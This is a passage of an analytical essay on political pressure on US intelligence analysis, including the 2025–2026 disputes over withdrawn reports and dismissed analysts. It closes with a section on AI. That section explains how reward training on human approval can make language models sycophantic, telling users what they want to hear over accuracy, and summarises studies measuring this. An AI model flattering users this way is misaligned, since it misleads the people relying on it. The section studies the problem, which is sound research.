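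Nixon and Kissinger did have legitimate complaints. The Church Committee, which investigated the intelligence agencies for the Senate in the mid-1970s, concluded that both men were "genuinely interested" in better intelligence from the CIA. It found that Kissinger's small staff produced more timely and useful analysis of subjects such as missile programs because it worked closely with senior officials and knew what they needed.

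In November 1971 Nixon created a committee under Kissinger to evaluate intelligence "from the viewpoint of the intelligence consumer." Its working group considered a new questionnaire on satisfaction with the estimates and a formal role for policymakers in planning them. John Huizenga, who chaired the Board of National Estimates, the office's senior panel, objected that policymakers would interfere for "parochial self-interested reasons." He won for the time being, and the group dropped the plan for a formal role by the end of 1972. But Huizenga had also rejected formal feedback, which could have helped the office identify complaints it could fix without changing its judgments.

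### The end of the Office of National Estimates

Nixon dismissed Helms after winning reelection in November 1972 and replaced him with Schlesinger. *Nixon's Axe Man* quotes Gates's recollection that Schlesinger had a mandate from Nixon "to shake things up." William Colby succeeded Schlesinger in 1973 and that autumn replaced the Office of National Estimates with national intelligence officers, each responsible for a region or subject and reporting directly to him. He told them to keep in close personal contact with Kissinger's staff and to present alternative views objectively.

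Colby later explained that the board had developed an ivory-tower mentality. Many of its members had spent most of their careers at the CIA and had fixed views opposed to the Pentagon's. Nixon and Kissinger had also shut them out of sensitive dealings with foreign governments. Analysts should not have fixed views, but the board's disagreement with the Pentagon was a fault only if the Pentagon was right. And if being shut out left the board knowing too little about policy, the White House was partly responsible.

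The change pleased Kissinger's staff. In *Memorandum From Andrew W. Marshall of the National Security Council Staff*, Marshall called it basically good, though he worried that the new officers would just keep producing estimates instead of directing collection and analysis across the agencies. Brent Scowcroft, then Kissinger's deputy, attached a handwritten note: "Even change for change sake in this case might be good for the product." He didn't mention any fault the reorganization would correct.

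Pulcini suggests that Colby may have acted to keep the White House from imposing a reorganization of its own. But the president's board of outside advisers on intelligence kept attacking the estimates of Soviet forces, and in 1976 a panel of outside experts known as Team B wrote a competing assessment. The CIA's *National Intelligence Production* (1976) noted that people were still debating whether the old system or the new one was better.

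White House criticism also led to a more modest reform. In 1974 a small Product Review Division began to check finished intelligence systematically. One summary that November judged more than half of 99 current reports to be "marginal" or "filler." Reviewers found titles that the text didn't support, dubious sourcing and overstatement, which are faults whatever policy a reader favors. Marchio quotes the division's deputy chief warning that the reviewers were "about as welcome in some quarters as tax collectors." The program lasted only 20 months.

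### The assessment of Tren de Aragua

In January 2025, days after Donald Trump returned to office, the White House asked the National Intelligence Council whether Venezuela's government had directed a criminal gang, Tren de Aragua, to invade the United States. Curlee, who was on the National Security Council staff, sent the request. She writes that the question came from Stephen Miller, the homeland security adviser, and closely matched the wording of the Alien Enemies Act of 1798. The administration wanted to use that law against Venezuelans it accused of belonging to the gang. The question was proper, since officials had a decision to make and the answer bore directly on it.

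In February the council judged that the Venezuelan government was probably not directing the gang. Just Security's *When Intelligence Stops Bounding Uncertainty* describes what followed. The assessment leaked to the press in late March, and Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, called the leak a "politicization of intelligence." In emails that came out later, her chief of staff, Joe Kent, told the council's leaders to revise the assessment so that nobody could use it "against the DNI or POTUS," meaning Gabbard or the president. In early April the council finished a version with softer language but the same judgment. Gabbard's office released it in early May under the Freedom of Information Act, and within days she fired the council's acting chair and his deputy.

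Gabbard's deputy chief of staff called the two officials "Biden holdovers" and said Gabbard had removed them for "politicizing intelligence." Tompkins's *Addressing Politicization in Intelligence* also quotes ODNI as saying the dismissals were necessary "to end the weaponization and politicization of the intelligence community." Veteran intelligence officials replied that the two had lost their jobs for refusing "a nakedly political request." According to Curlee, Kent pressed the acting chair to "rethink" the assessment, and the chair refused.

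Kent's email is the critics' best evidence because it gives a reason for the revision unrelated to accuracy. A manager can properly ask analysts to recheck a sensitive judgment or rewrite a sentence that opponents might quote misleadingly. But the analysts revised this assessment and reached the same conclusion, and the officials' public explanations identify no error in either version. Gabbard may have had unpublished evidence of political misconduct, but outsiders can see only that two officials stood by an unwelcome judgment and were fired after it became public.

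Curlee witnessed the request, but she is a critic of the administration and says it fired her from the White House staff in 2025. Her account of the acting chair's refusal is more convincing because Just Security's description of the two versions supports it.

Gabbard also moved the council from CIA headquarters to her own and added a group to review sensitive assessments before other agencies commented on them. Even so, there is evidence that the dismissals didn't silence the council. Griffin mentions a report, revealed by The Washington Post in March 2026, in which the council judged that even a large-scale American assault would be unlikely to oust Iran's military and clerical establishment.

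Curlee and Feinberg report that Bill Pulte, who became acting director in June 2026 after Gabbard resigned, dismissed at least 21 of the council's career staff. These cuts are harder to interpret than the 2025 dismissals. Lillis, Holmes and colleagues report in *Trump's new intelligence chief takes over an office in turmoil* (2026) that people in both parties agreed ODNI had grown too large, so a desire to save money could explain some of the cuts.

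### The strikes on Iran

In March 2025 the intelligence agencies assessed that Iran was not currently trying to build a nuclear weapon. Trump publicly rejected this in June. Gabbard responded that people had taken the assessment "out of context," that she agreed with the president, and that Iran could produce a weapon "within weeks to months." The assessment and her claim about the timeline could both be true, because one was about what Iran was doing and the other about what it could do. But Gabbard changed her emphasis only after Trump objected, and the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee said he was "hugely concerned" about political interference.

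The United States struck Iran's nuclear sites later that month, and officials publicly disagreed about the damage. The administration then fired the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency. Curlee says it did so because the agency's damage assessments contradicted the president. She says this in a single sentence and doesn't give the administration's reason, so her account alone isn't enough to establish why the administration fired him.

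Her charge is worrying because early estimates of bomb damage will sometimes be wrong even if analysts do everything right. In the first few days, they may have photographs of the holes in the ground but know little about the tunnels underneath. An administration could reasonably remove a director who had ignored evidence or presented a guess as a certainty. But if it removes one because an honest early estimate embarrassed the president, the next director has a reason to wait to report until the president has said how the attack went.

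### Reopening the 2016 election assessment

Sometimes a dissatisfied policymaker finds real faults. After Trump's first election victory, the agencies assessed that Russia had interfered in the 2016 campaign to help him. In July 2025 the CIA, now led by John Ratcliffe, released a review of how they had reached that judgment. Curlee, who condemns the campaign against the assessment, accepts that the review identified three problems:

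- the analysts had worked on a compressed timeline;
- the agencies had restricted access to the intelligence too tightly;
- they had included the Steele dossier, a collection of unverified claims about Trump and Russia, over the objections of senior analysts.

These are serious criticisms by the agencies' own standards. Analysts in a hurry have less time to consider alternatives, and when few colleagues can see the evidence, it gets less scrutiny. The decision about the dossier is the most troubling, because the senior analysts' objections should have kept weak material out.

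Ratcliffe concluded that the agency heads at the time had "created a politically charged environment that triggered an atypical analytic process." The assessment's principal author, who has since retired, denied that senior officials had interfered with the findings on Russia and called the review "100 percent a political move designed to placate President Trump." Both could be partly right, because leaders can rush the work and add a bad source without dictating the conclusion.

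The faults also don't show that the conclusion was wrong. A bipartisan Senate Intelligence Committee inquiry had endorsed the assessment, and the senators who endorsed it included Marco Rubio, later Trump's secretary of state. To correct the record, an agency could have published the faults, explained how much each weakened the judgment, and changed its procedures. The administration went much further. Former CIA director John Brennan faced a criminal referral over the assessment, and the FBI interviewed him. Analysts who see that may start to avoid the subject itself, as well as the mistakes.

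### Nineteen reports withdrawn

On 20 February 2026 the CIA (2026) announced that Ratcliffe had ordered the retraction or substantial revision of 19 intelligence products. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board, the same body that had attacked the Soviet estimates in the 1970s, had identified them after reviewing hundreds of reports from the past decade. An internal review led by Ratcliffe's deputy, Michael Ellis, agreed that they fell short. The CIA released redacted versions of three:

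- a January 2015 report on pressure against LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa;
- a July 2020 report on how shortages of contraceptives during the pandemic threatened economic development;
- an October 2021 report on women who recruited for violent white extremist movements.

The CIA said the 19 products broke the tradecraft standards and were not independent of political considerations. Ratcliffe said there was "absolutely no room for bias" in the agency's work. The charge could have merit even if every sentence in the reports was accurate because, as Pillar argued about Iraq and al-Qaida, an agency can give policymakers a distorted picture through its choice of subjects. Analysts who write about contraceptives because the White House cares about the subject may be neglecting a more serious threat.

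Stabile (2026), in *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics*, gives the opposing view. Former officials who read the three reports found no sign of bias or poor tradecraft, and suggested that the reports "simply reflected the policy priorities of past administrations." If so, the analysts had studied what their readers cared about, as expert panels had urged since the 1990s. Tompkins, who takes no side in these disputes, points out that the agencies' annual threat assessments have given climate change and immigration more or less prominence depending on how readers would receive them. He finds no clear line in law or policy between proper responsiveness and improper influence, so work that serves one president well can look biased to the next.

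The dates complicate both arguments. The three reports appeared under Obama, Trump and Biden, and the one about contraceptives came out during Trump's own first term, so it is hard to explain all three as attempts to please whoever was president.

Stabile also checks the report on extremism against other evidence. The report focused on supporters of groups such as National Action and the Nordic Resistance Movement, both of which the first Trump administration had named in its 2018 counterterrorism strategy. It warned that women were taking on new roles in propaganda and recruitment. In 2025 a court sentenced Dallas Humber, a woman who had handled propaganda and recruitment for the extremist Terrorgram Collective, to 30 years in prison. One case can't prove a trend, and an accurate report can still be slanted, but if the CIA thinks this one was, it should be able to show where.

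### Telling correction from retaliation

An outsider usually can't know why an official withdrew a report or fired an analyst, but some kinds of evidence can help.

| Evidence | Suggests correction | Suggests retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | They identify a passage and the standard it broke | They mention only bias, loyalty or embarrassment |
| Timing | Action follows new evidence or a completed review | Action follows bad publicity or a leader's anger |
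| Treatment of welcome reports | They get the same scrutiny | Nobody checks them |
| Independent review | The reviewers have nothing to gain from the result | The reviewers depend on the person who complained |

Ratcliffe's review of the 2016 assessment gives the best written reasons, because readers can use them to judge whether including the dossier was a mistake. The announcement about the 19 products says that they broke the standards, but not which standard each one broke. It also describes the three published reports as departing from "the President's expectations" of independence, although the directive on analytic standards doesn't depend on what a president expects. In August 2025 Gabbard revoked 37 people's security clearances for what Curlee quotes as the "politicization or weaponization of intelligence," a general charge that doesn't specify what each person did.

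Timing is weaker evidence of a political motive. Gabbard fired the council's leaders shortly after the public saw their assessment, rather than when they first wrote it in February, which suggests that publicity mattered more than any flaw in the analysis. Ratcliffe withdrew reports that were four to 11 years old, which few policymakers can still have been relying on. But a new director can't review his predecessors' work until he takes over, so a delay of years doesn't prove that he acted for political reasons.

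It would be more revealing to know whether the board treated reports on all subjects equally. Suppose the advisory board read 300 reports, 60 of them on subjects the administration disliked, and serious flaws were equally common in both groups. About four of the 19 bad reports should then concern the disliked subjects. If all 19 did, either those reports were much worse or the board had examined them more harshly. The three titles the CIA published can't help distinguish these explanations, because the agency chose them as examples. The CIA could publish how many reports on each subject were reviewed and withdrawn without revealing any secrets.

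An even-handed review of political pressure on the election assessments would examine the China material that Ratcliffe insisted on adding in 2020 as closely as it examines the 2016 assessment. Someone other than Ratcliffe would have to conduct the review.

The CIA called the advisory board's review independent. The board is separate from the CIA, but the president appoints its members. According to Stabile, they include Devin Nunes, a former congressman who had disputed the intelligence on the 2016 election, and Katie Miller, who is married to Stephen Miller. Ellis, who led the second review, was Ratcliffe's deputy. It would be more convincing to mix the 19 reports with others that the administration liked, remove the dates, and have experienced graders from outside the CIA score them all without knowing which ones the CIA had withdrawn.

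### Who could investigate now

Ratcliffe still runs the CIA. The Senate confirmed Jay Clayton as director of national intelligence in July 2026 by 51 votes to 47. He was still in office on 18 November, when he testified to a House committee (IBTimes UK, *CIA and US Spy Chiefs Hit by Data Breach*). On taking office, he said the agencies must make sure that nobody uses their work for political purposes (Guldogan, 2026, *Jay Clayton sworn in as 9th US director of national intelligence*). Griffin doubts that this reassured analysts, since Clayton had not felt able to tell Congress who won the 2020 election. Lillis and colleagues expected Ratcliffe to remain the administration's leading voice on intelligence, and cite sources who said he had resisted some of Pulte's more extreme ideas.

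Some analysts have apparently become more cautious, which fits the growing worry about political influence in the CIA's 2026 survey. Two former officials and a current one said that some analysts avoid writing assessments that conflict with the White House's views because they fear retaliation, according to *US intelligence sharing on Iran, global threats slowing down under Donald Trump*, a Reuters report carried in The Jerusalem Post. The officials didn't say which subjects the analysts avoid, so nobody can check the claim against published reports.

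Reuters also reported that the CIA had stopped writing assessments jointly with the National Intelligence Council because of a feud with Gabbard's office. The CIA said it "participates fully" in the council's work. Another version of the Reuters story, excerpted in Drudge Retort's *US Intelligence Sharing Has Fractured Under Trump*, says the CIA has recently resumed co-writing some assessments. The dispute may have deprived policymakers of joint assessments even where no analyst was afraid to write one.

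Congress could obtain the drafts and emails that outsiders lack. After the Democrats won the November 2026 midterm elections, Intelligence Online's *La CIA de John Ratcliffe à l'épreuve du tsunami démocrate des midterms* (2026) predicted that Ratcliffe would have to answer to the new majority about the politicization of intelligence. Democrats would have their own reasons to fault him, just as he had reasons to fault the 2016 assessment. Their inquiry would be more credible if it also examined intelligence that Democrats had welcomed.

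## What protects honest analysis from the wish to please?

Congress usually investigates after someone has changed a report or dismissed an analyst. American law and agency rules include several safeguards meant to work earlier. To judge a safeguard, it helps to know which kind of pressure it can block, who controls it, and what happened when someone relied on it.

| Safeguard | What it can block | Who controls it |
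|---|---|---|
| Legal duty of independence, with reviews of finished reports | Slanting that shows in the published text | The director of national intelligence |
| Analytic ombudsman | A change that an analyst notices and reports | The director, who chooses the ombudsman |
| Recorded dissent | The removal of disagreement before a policymaker reads the report | Whoever leads the drafting |
| Competing analyses | The bias of a single office | Whoever chooses the competitors |
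| Appeals against the loss of a security clearance | Punishment for unwelcome work | The agency head, who can ignore the appeal panel |

Most of these safeguards need a draft to work on, so they do little about subjects that analysts avoid because they expect trouble.

### The duty of independence

The U.S. *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act* (2004), which created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, bars the director from being located within the Executive Office of the President. This puts some distance between the director and the White House staff, but the president still chooses the director.

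The law also requires the director to make someone responsible for ensuring that finished intelligence is objective and "independent of political considerations." That person regularly reviews reports but is not allowed to help produce them. The law's current text, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Assignment of Responsibilities Relating to Analytic Integrity*, sets no penalty for a director who ignores the reviews. The detailed standards are in a directive that a director can rewrite.

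There is little evidence that the reviews catch politicization. ODNI's graders found no sign of the pressure that the ombudsman uncovered behind the 2020 election reports. The reviews may still discourage crude slanting, since analysts and managers know that someone may grade the result.

The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (U.S. Congress, December 2025) requires a yearly survey of intelligence employees about objectivity, which ODNI had already run since 2006. For two years, five agencies must also ask their own staff about bias and politicization, and whether anyone who saw a problem took it to an ombudsman. The ombudsman question is useful because few complaints could mean either that analysts have few problems or that they don't trust the ombudsman.

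The same act requires the director to send Congress a list of every report that someone has brought to ODNI's ombudsman. Previously, the director had to provide only the number and themes of the complaints. But the act also ended the yearly briefing to Congress on the graders' reviews of analytic quality. The list is due each February, but the requirement expires in December 2027, so the director will have to send only two lists unless Congress renews it.

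### An ombudsman who investigated his own bosses

The 2004 law lets the ombudsman counsel analysts, arbitrate disputes, make recommendations and open inquiries, but not order a correction or stop a report. It also doesn't protect the ombudsman from dismissal.

Zulauf (2021), in *Safeguarding Objectivity in Intelligence Analysis*, describes how he used these powers to investigate the 2020 election reports. The analysts who spoke to him had all gone to their managers first, and almost all said their managers had not resolved their concerns. They then went to the ombudsmen of their own agencies, three of whom came to Zulauf. He and his deputy told their boss, John Ratcliffe, then director of national intelligence, that he and other leaders had violated the law and intelligence directives. Zulauf had a signed resignation letter in his pocket in case Ratcliffe tried to fire him.

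Ratcliffe made sure the ombudsman's report went to Congress unchanged, although he expected criticism. His successor, Avril Haines, accepted its findings, and ODNI added lessons on politicization to its course for new analysts. This case is the best evidence that an ombudsman can be effective even when the accused are top officials.

The case is also evidence that the arrangement is fragile. The report depended on several analysts risking their careers and on Ratcliffe letting it through. He had some reason to let it through because it also criticized analysts who didn't want the Trump administration to use their work on China. A director with nothing to gain might have suppressed it. The report reached the Senate in January 2021, two months after the election, so it exposed the changes to the intelligence reports too late to help anyone who had relied on them.

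Curlee calls the ombudsman's office "a complaint box held by the perpetrator." Her criticism applies when the pressure comes from the director or the White House, because the ombudsman then depends on the accused person for staff, access and a job, and enforces that person's standards. But she overstates the case, since many complaints concern a middle manager whom the director would be glad to correct.

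### Dissent and competition

An agency that disagrees with a joint judgment can record its dissent in the text. This prevents a false appearance of unanimity only if the drafters leave the dissent in and policymakers read it. In 1985 Gates persuaded the State Department's intelligence bureau to drop a footnote about Iran's stability. The dissent on China stayed in the 2021 election assessment. On Iraq, the dissents reached officials but stayed classified while the administration made its case to the public.

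The Silberman-Robb commission, which studied the intelligence errors about Iraq's weapons, worried that drafting National Intelligence Estimates could turn into a search for consensus. In its chapter *Analysis* (2005), it urged drafters to highlight and explore dissenting views. It also wanted separate agencies to keep their own analysts so they could test one another's conclusions.

The commission preferred to assign a devil's advocate case by case, and opposed giving the job of disagreeing to one permanent office, because colleagues would stop taking the office seriously, good analysts wouldn't want to work there, and it would eventually develop biases of its own. Assigning the role this way also reduces the problem of analysts who invent a warning to seem talented, because everyone knows the devil's advocate is arguing on assignment.

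As evidence that competition can help, the commission cited a CIA unit that wrote speculative papers challenging conventional wisdom. It said the unit had been especially valuable on Libya but kept the details classified, so outsiders can't judge how much it contributed.

Competition between analysts can also make politicization easier. Before the Iraq war, Curlee writes, the Pentagon's Office of Special Plans passed raw intelligence to senior officials outside the normal channels. Those officials got their second opinion from a department run by policymakers. Competing analysis is a safeguard when someone with no stake in the answer chooses the competing analysts, and when those analysts answer the same question from the same evidence.

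Tompkins proposes a simpler form of competition, in which analysts publish the evidence for and against every serious hypothesis in one report. A policymaker who wants to quote the welcome explanation would at least find the unwelcome one beside it. Tompkins also wants analysts to keep fuller records of why they set weak sources aside, which would help an ombudsman or a congressional committee reconstruct how a judgment changed.

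Tompkins's other suggestion is riskier. When a conclusion is too unwelcome to publish, he says, analysts could instead list the signs that would show whether it was true, and let policymakers recognize them when they are ready. In the embassy example, the report would tell the official to watch for closed markets and troop movements, but would leave out the 69 percent chance that the ceasefire will collapse. This is better than publishing nothing, but the official could read the list and still believe that the analysts expect peace. The wish to avoid offending her would then have changed the message. Tompkins accepts that political pressure will make analysis worse than it should be, and is trying to limit the damage.

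### Curlee's proposals

The firings and loss of clearances described in the previous section can frighten analysts who have never received an improper request. An employee who loses a clearance in retaliation for whistleblowing can appeal to a panel, but Curlee notes that the agency head can ignore its advice. In July 2026 she proposed that Congress:

- write the analytic standards into law;
- require a written reason for any recall or substantive revision of a report, notify the intelligence committees and preserve the dissents;
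- give the ombudsman an inspector general's protections, a direct line to the committees, and advance written notice before removal;
- require written notice when someone removes the National Intelligence Council's chair or one of its national intelligence officers, with an independent review by the ombudsman;
- make the clearance panel's findings binding, and ban revocations that punish protected activity or hit former officials in bulk.

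The second proposal would have been useful in February 2026, when the CIA withdrew or revised 19 reports without saying which standard each one had broken. Under her rule, directors could still overrule their analysts, "but not in the dark." Notice of a dismissal would add less, because the public learned of the 2025 council firings almost immediately. The public lacked an explanation from someone who didn't work for the person who ordered the firings, so the ombudsman's review is the more important half of that proposal.

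The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 5 August, recommends a bill that would write Directive 203 into law. The bill would also require agencies to tell Congress when they use certain powers to declassify intelligence, or when they refer a current or former employee for criminal investigation. The committee's section-by-section summary lists no new protection for the ombudsman, no notice of dismissals from the council and no binding clearance appeals, so the bill would do more to strengthen the rules than to strengthen the people meant to enforce them.

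Putting the standards into law could make them too rigid. ODNI can revise a directive on its own, but changing a law would take another act of Congress, even for a detail such as whether "likely" begins at 55 or 60 percent. A deeper problem is that, as Tompkins points out, no clear line separates proper responsiveness from improper influence. If the directive's demand for political independence became a legal duty for every analyst, a new administration could accuse its predecessor's analysts of breaking the law merely for studying what policymakers asked about. Congress could avoid much of this by legislating only a few duties, such as preserving dissents and explaining withdrawals, and leaving the details to the directive.

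The number of notices depends on what counts as a "substantive revision." Brian Holmes writes in The Strategy Bridge that the agencies complete hundreds of analytic products a day. If they publish 300 a day, 250 days a year, and substantively revise 1 percent, the committees would receive 750 notices a year. Staff would soon stop reading them, and a report withdrawn for political reasons could pass unnoticed among the routine updates. A rule limited to withdrawals and reversed judgments would produce far fewer notices.

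The objection about executive authority is strongest against binding clearance appeals. The president is responsible for protecting secrets, and a panel could mistakenly leave an untrustworthy person with access to them. Rules that only require notice or reasons avoid this problem because the director still decides. They are also weaker, since they work only if members of Congress want to act on what they learn, which may depend on the members' own political preferences.

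Curlee doubts that any reform could restrain an administration willing to bend the law. She aims to make it harder for an administration to attack its own analysts, which is realistic. An official who has to send Congress a written reason and wait before punishing an analyst may decide it isn't worth the trouble.

### Changing the questions on the form

All these safeguards are meant to stop pressure after it has started. An agency can also remove one source of that pressure by changing how it asks policymakers for feedback and what it does with the answers.

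Holmes argues in The Strategy Bridge that agencies should require readers to give digital feedback in exchange for intelligence products, and then combine the results. An agency might learn, for example, that 82 percent of under secretaries had found a report "insightful." This would reduce the bias caused by readers who never reply, although some would probably choose any answer just to open the next document. But asking whether a report was insightful is a poor way to protect honest analysis, since an official can easily find a report insightful because it supports her views.

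A better feedback form would ask about relevance, timing, clarity and agreement separately. The questions suggested earlier, about the official's decision, her deadline and the probability she remembers from the report, cover the first three. To measure agreement, the form should also ask what probability she would give the event herself. The agency should use her answer to help interpret the others, never as a grade. If readers call reports irrelevant mainly when they disagree with the forecasts, the agency will know to discount that complaint.

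Reading the report may influence the policymaker's answer, so an interviewer should also ask for her estimate beforehand, as in the test of ratings proposed earlier. Tetlock's experiments suggest that analysts must not see her estimate until they have finished the report, and that the interviewer shouldn't ask her to defend it. Some officials will refuse to answer for fear of a leak. An agency could offer broad ranges instead of exact percentages and ask only about a sample of reports.

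After the event, an interviewer should tell the official what happened and ask her to rate the report again. If the outcome becomes known, the analyst has less to gain from agreeing with her, as the calculation for delayed ratings showed. These second ratings will miss officials who have left the government. The agency could still invite them to answer, or have independent graders score the forecast, but a successor who never used the report can't take their place because he can't say whether it helped.

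Individual ratings should stay out of promotion files. Analysts need to see the comments to learn, for example, that a report arrived late, but a promotion panel doesn't need to know that an assistant secretary gave the report 2 out of 5. The panel could use tradecraft grades and, where there are enough clear outcomes to measure it, accuracy. A 2022 law, reproduced by PolicyRisk, required agencies to tell Congress how they consider the tradecraft standards in analysts' evaluations, bonuses and promotions.

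The number of reports an analyst writes would be a poor substitute for policymaker satisfaction as a measure of analysis. The Silberman-Robb commission found in *Analysis* that agencies often rewarded quantity over depth. One analyst working on Iraq had so many daily pieces to write that he stopped reading incoming intelligence and left it to a junior colleague who knew nothing about Iraq's weapons.

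If satisfaction scores were kept out of analysts' personnel files, managers would still remember a compliment from the White House, but they would have no written score to cite. A rule against using praise as evidence would also give an analyst passed over for promotion grounds to complain.

Agencies have already tried some of these ideas. The Department of Homeland Security uses forms with separate questions on usefulness and timeliness, ODNI surveys policymakers annually on several qualities, and ODNI's graders have checked the accuracy of old judgments on request. Holmes's exchange of feedback for products is a proposal, as are four other ideas: recording the official's view in advance, asking her for a second rating, keeping ratings away from promotion panels, and separating the ratings of welcome and unwelcome reports. The case for those four rests on economic models and laboratory experiments,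 which are weaker evidence than a successful trial in an intelligence agency would be.

### Two offices with misleading averages

Suppose two offices each send a policymaker 100 reports in a year, and she rates each report from 1 to 5. An evaluator who doesn't know which office wrote a report, or how she rated it, marks it "welcome" if its main judgment supports her policy and "unwelcome" if that judgment undercuts her policy.

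| | North office | South office |
|---|---|---|
| Number of welcome reports | 80 | 40 |
| Average rating of welcome reports | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Number of unwelcome reports | 20 | 60 |
| Average rating of unwelcome reports | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Average rating of all 100 reports | 3.76 | 3.30 |

The overall averages are:

North: (80 × 4.2 + 20 × 2.0) / 100 = 3.76.

South: (40 × 4.5 + 60 × 2.5) / 100 = 3.30.

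South has a higher rating than North for both welcome and unwelcome reports. Its overall average is lower only because it delivers three times as much bad news. An agency that relied on that average might promote North's chief. If each office had written 50 reports of each kind and kept the same ratings within each group, North would have averaged 3.1 and South 3.5. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

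The table also shows that the policymaker rates each office at least two points higher, on a five-point scale, when its judgment supports the policy. Unwelcome reports might simply be worse, so the agency should compare their tradecraft grades with those of welcome reports. If the grades are equal, the gap in ratings suggests that this policymaker is mostly rating agreement.

The agency still wouldn't know why North has so much good news. North may cover countries where the policy is working, or it may be turning doubtful cases into welcome forecasts. Checking the forecasts against outcomes could help distinguish these explanations. Suppose that 50 of North's 80 welcome forecasts prove right, or 63 percent, compared with 17 of its 20 unwelcome ones, or 85 percent. That would suggest North demands stronger evidence before it delivers bad news. The difference would justify comparing the drafts,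 though it wouldn't be proof, because the welcome forecasts may have concerned harder questions.

One year's ratings may also be too few. If ratings within each group typically differ from that group's average by about 1.2 points, chance alone could plausibly produce the half-point difference in average rating between North's 20 unwelcome reports and South's 60. The agency should collect ratings from more than one policymaker over several years before it rewards South or investigates North. It should also record whether each report was welcome or unwelcome separately for each reader, because a forecast that undercuts the defense secretary's policy may please the secretary of state.

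## Why does AI trained on human approval flatter its users, and is the problem the same?

An intelligence agency can keep satisfaction scores out of its promotion files, but AI companies can't as easily set aside people's ratings of chatbots, because they use those ratings to build the product. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that first learns to predict text from a huge collection of writing. Developers then train it further to give answers people prefer. This can lead to sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

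The problem is partly the same as the one analysts face, since in both cases people rate answers they can't check. But a model has no career to protect and no professional norms to rely on, and its developers adjust it directly to raise its ratings. They can also test it for flattery in ways that would be impossible with an analyst.

### How a small preference becomes a habit

Training on human preferences starts with people who read two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a second program that gives each answer a number called its reward. The rewards should predict which answer people will choose:

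P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here r(a) and r(b) are the rewards of the two answers. If the rewards are equal, people should choose each answer half the time. If they differ by 0.5, people should choose the answer with the higher reward 62 percent of the time, and if they differ by 2, 88 percent of the time.

Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the way it answered before. If this training works perfectly, the new probability of each answer is proportional to

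original probability × exp(r / β).

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. A smaller β means a weaker penalty and therefore stronger optimization.

Suppose a model flatters the user in 20 percent of its answers and is candid in the other 80 percent. Raters prefer the flattering answer 62 percent of the time, so it has a reward of 0.5 and the candid answer has a reward of 0. With β = 0.25, the weight of flattery is 0.2 × exp(0.5 / 0.25) = 1.48, and the weight of candor is still 0.8. The share of flattering answers after training is

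1.48 / (1.48 + 0.8) = 65 percent.

With β = 0.1, the share is 97 percent. The raters preferred the candid answer in 38 percent of their comparisons, but the trained model gives a candid answer only 3 percent of the time.

| Flattery before training | After training, β = 1 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 7% | 60% |
| 20% | 29% | 65% | 97% |

The table also shows that the effect of training depends on how often the model flattered beforehand. A model that almost never flattered stays fairly candid under moderate training, but strong training can make even that model flatter most of the time.

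Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this formula to work out when training increases flattery. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Their β is the inverse of the one used here, so a larger value means stronger optimization. Under weak optimization, flattery increases if flattering answers have a higher average reward than candid ones. Under strong optimization, a few answers with very high rewards can matter more than the average.

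An invented case shows how this can happen. Suppose candid answers have a reward of 0.2. Nine out of ten flattering answers are clumsy and have a reward of 0, but the tenth is charming and has a reward of 1. Raters choose the candid answer in about 53 percent of comparisons, so a developer might think the training is safe. With mild training (β = 1), flattery falls slightly, from 20 to 19 percent of answers, so a test at that point would miss the danger. With stronger training (β = 0.1), flattery rises to 99 percent, nearly all of it the charming kind.

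### Do raters prefer agreement?

The formula shows how a preference for flattery affects training, but not whether people have that preference. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested this using people's choices between pairs of answers, which the AI company Anthropic had collected to make its models more helpful. They described each pair by 23 features and estimated how each feature affected the choice. Other things being equal, people were somewhat more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, and also more likely to prefer a truthful one.

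Later research suggests that the preference for agreement is weaker. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three sets of human comparisons for the technology company Meta. They used an AI grader to judge how strongly each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement.

| Comparisons | Preferred answer agreed more | Equally | Less |
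|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's paid raters | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment, with raters in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable answer 59 percent of the time in the first two sets and 52 percent in the third. Much of this agreement was appropriate, because users are often right. The concern is agreement with users who are wrong, and there the three sets differed. When users made mistaken claims about morals or relationships, people in Chatbot Arena preferred the more agreeable answer 23 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. In Community Alignment, people preferred the less agreeable answer by 2 points.

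How researchers collected the ratings may explain part of this contrast. Chatbot Arena voters pick whichever answer they like, while Community Alignment was designed to study people's values and may have encouraged more careful judgment. If so, developers can reduce flattery by changing whom they ask and what they ask, much as an agency can by changing its feedback form.

Even a weak average preference for agreement can cause trouble on particular questions. Shapira and colleagues added a user's wrong belief to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average.

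The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, flattery increased on the questions where the reward model favored agreement and decreased on the others. This is good evidence that the reward model's preference determines whether optimization increases or decreases flattery. It also means that stronger optimization made the answers more honest on most questions.

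Shapira and colleagues suggest one reason why raters might reward a mistake. If the person who asked the question also rates the answer, the same misconception may affect both the question and the rating, and a correct answer will look wrong. They predict that using separate raters would produce less sycophantic models, but haven't tested this. Policymakers usually rate reports on questions they asked themselves, so by the same reasoning, having someone else rate the reports would make analysts less likely to flatter policymakers.

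Most of the flattery may also come from earlier stages of training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compares versions of several models saved at successive stages. It concludes that sycophancy arises mainly when models learn to predict text and then to imitate sample answers, and that later training on people's preferences between answers plays a secondary role.

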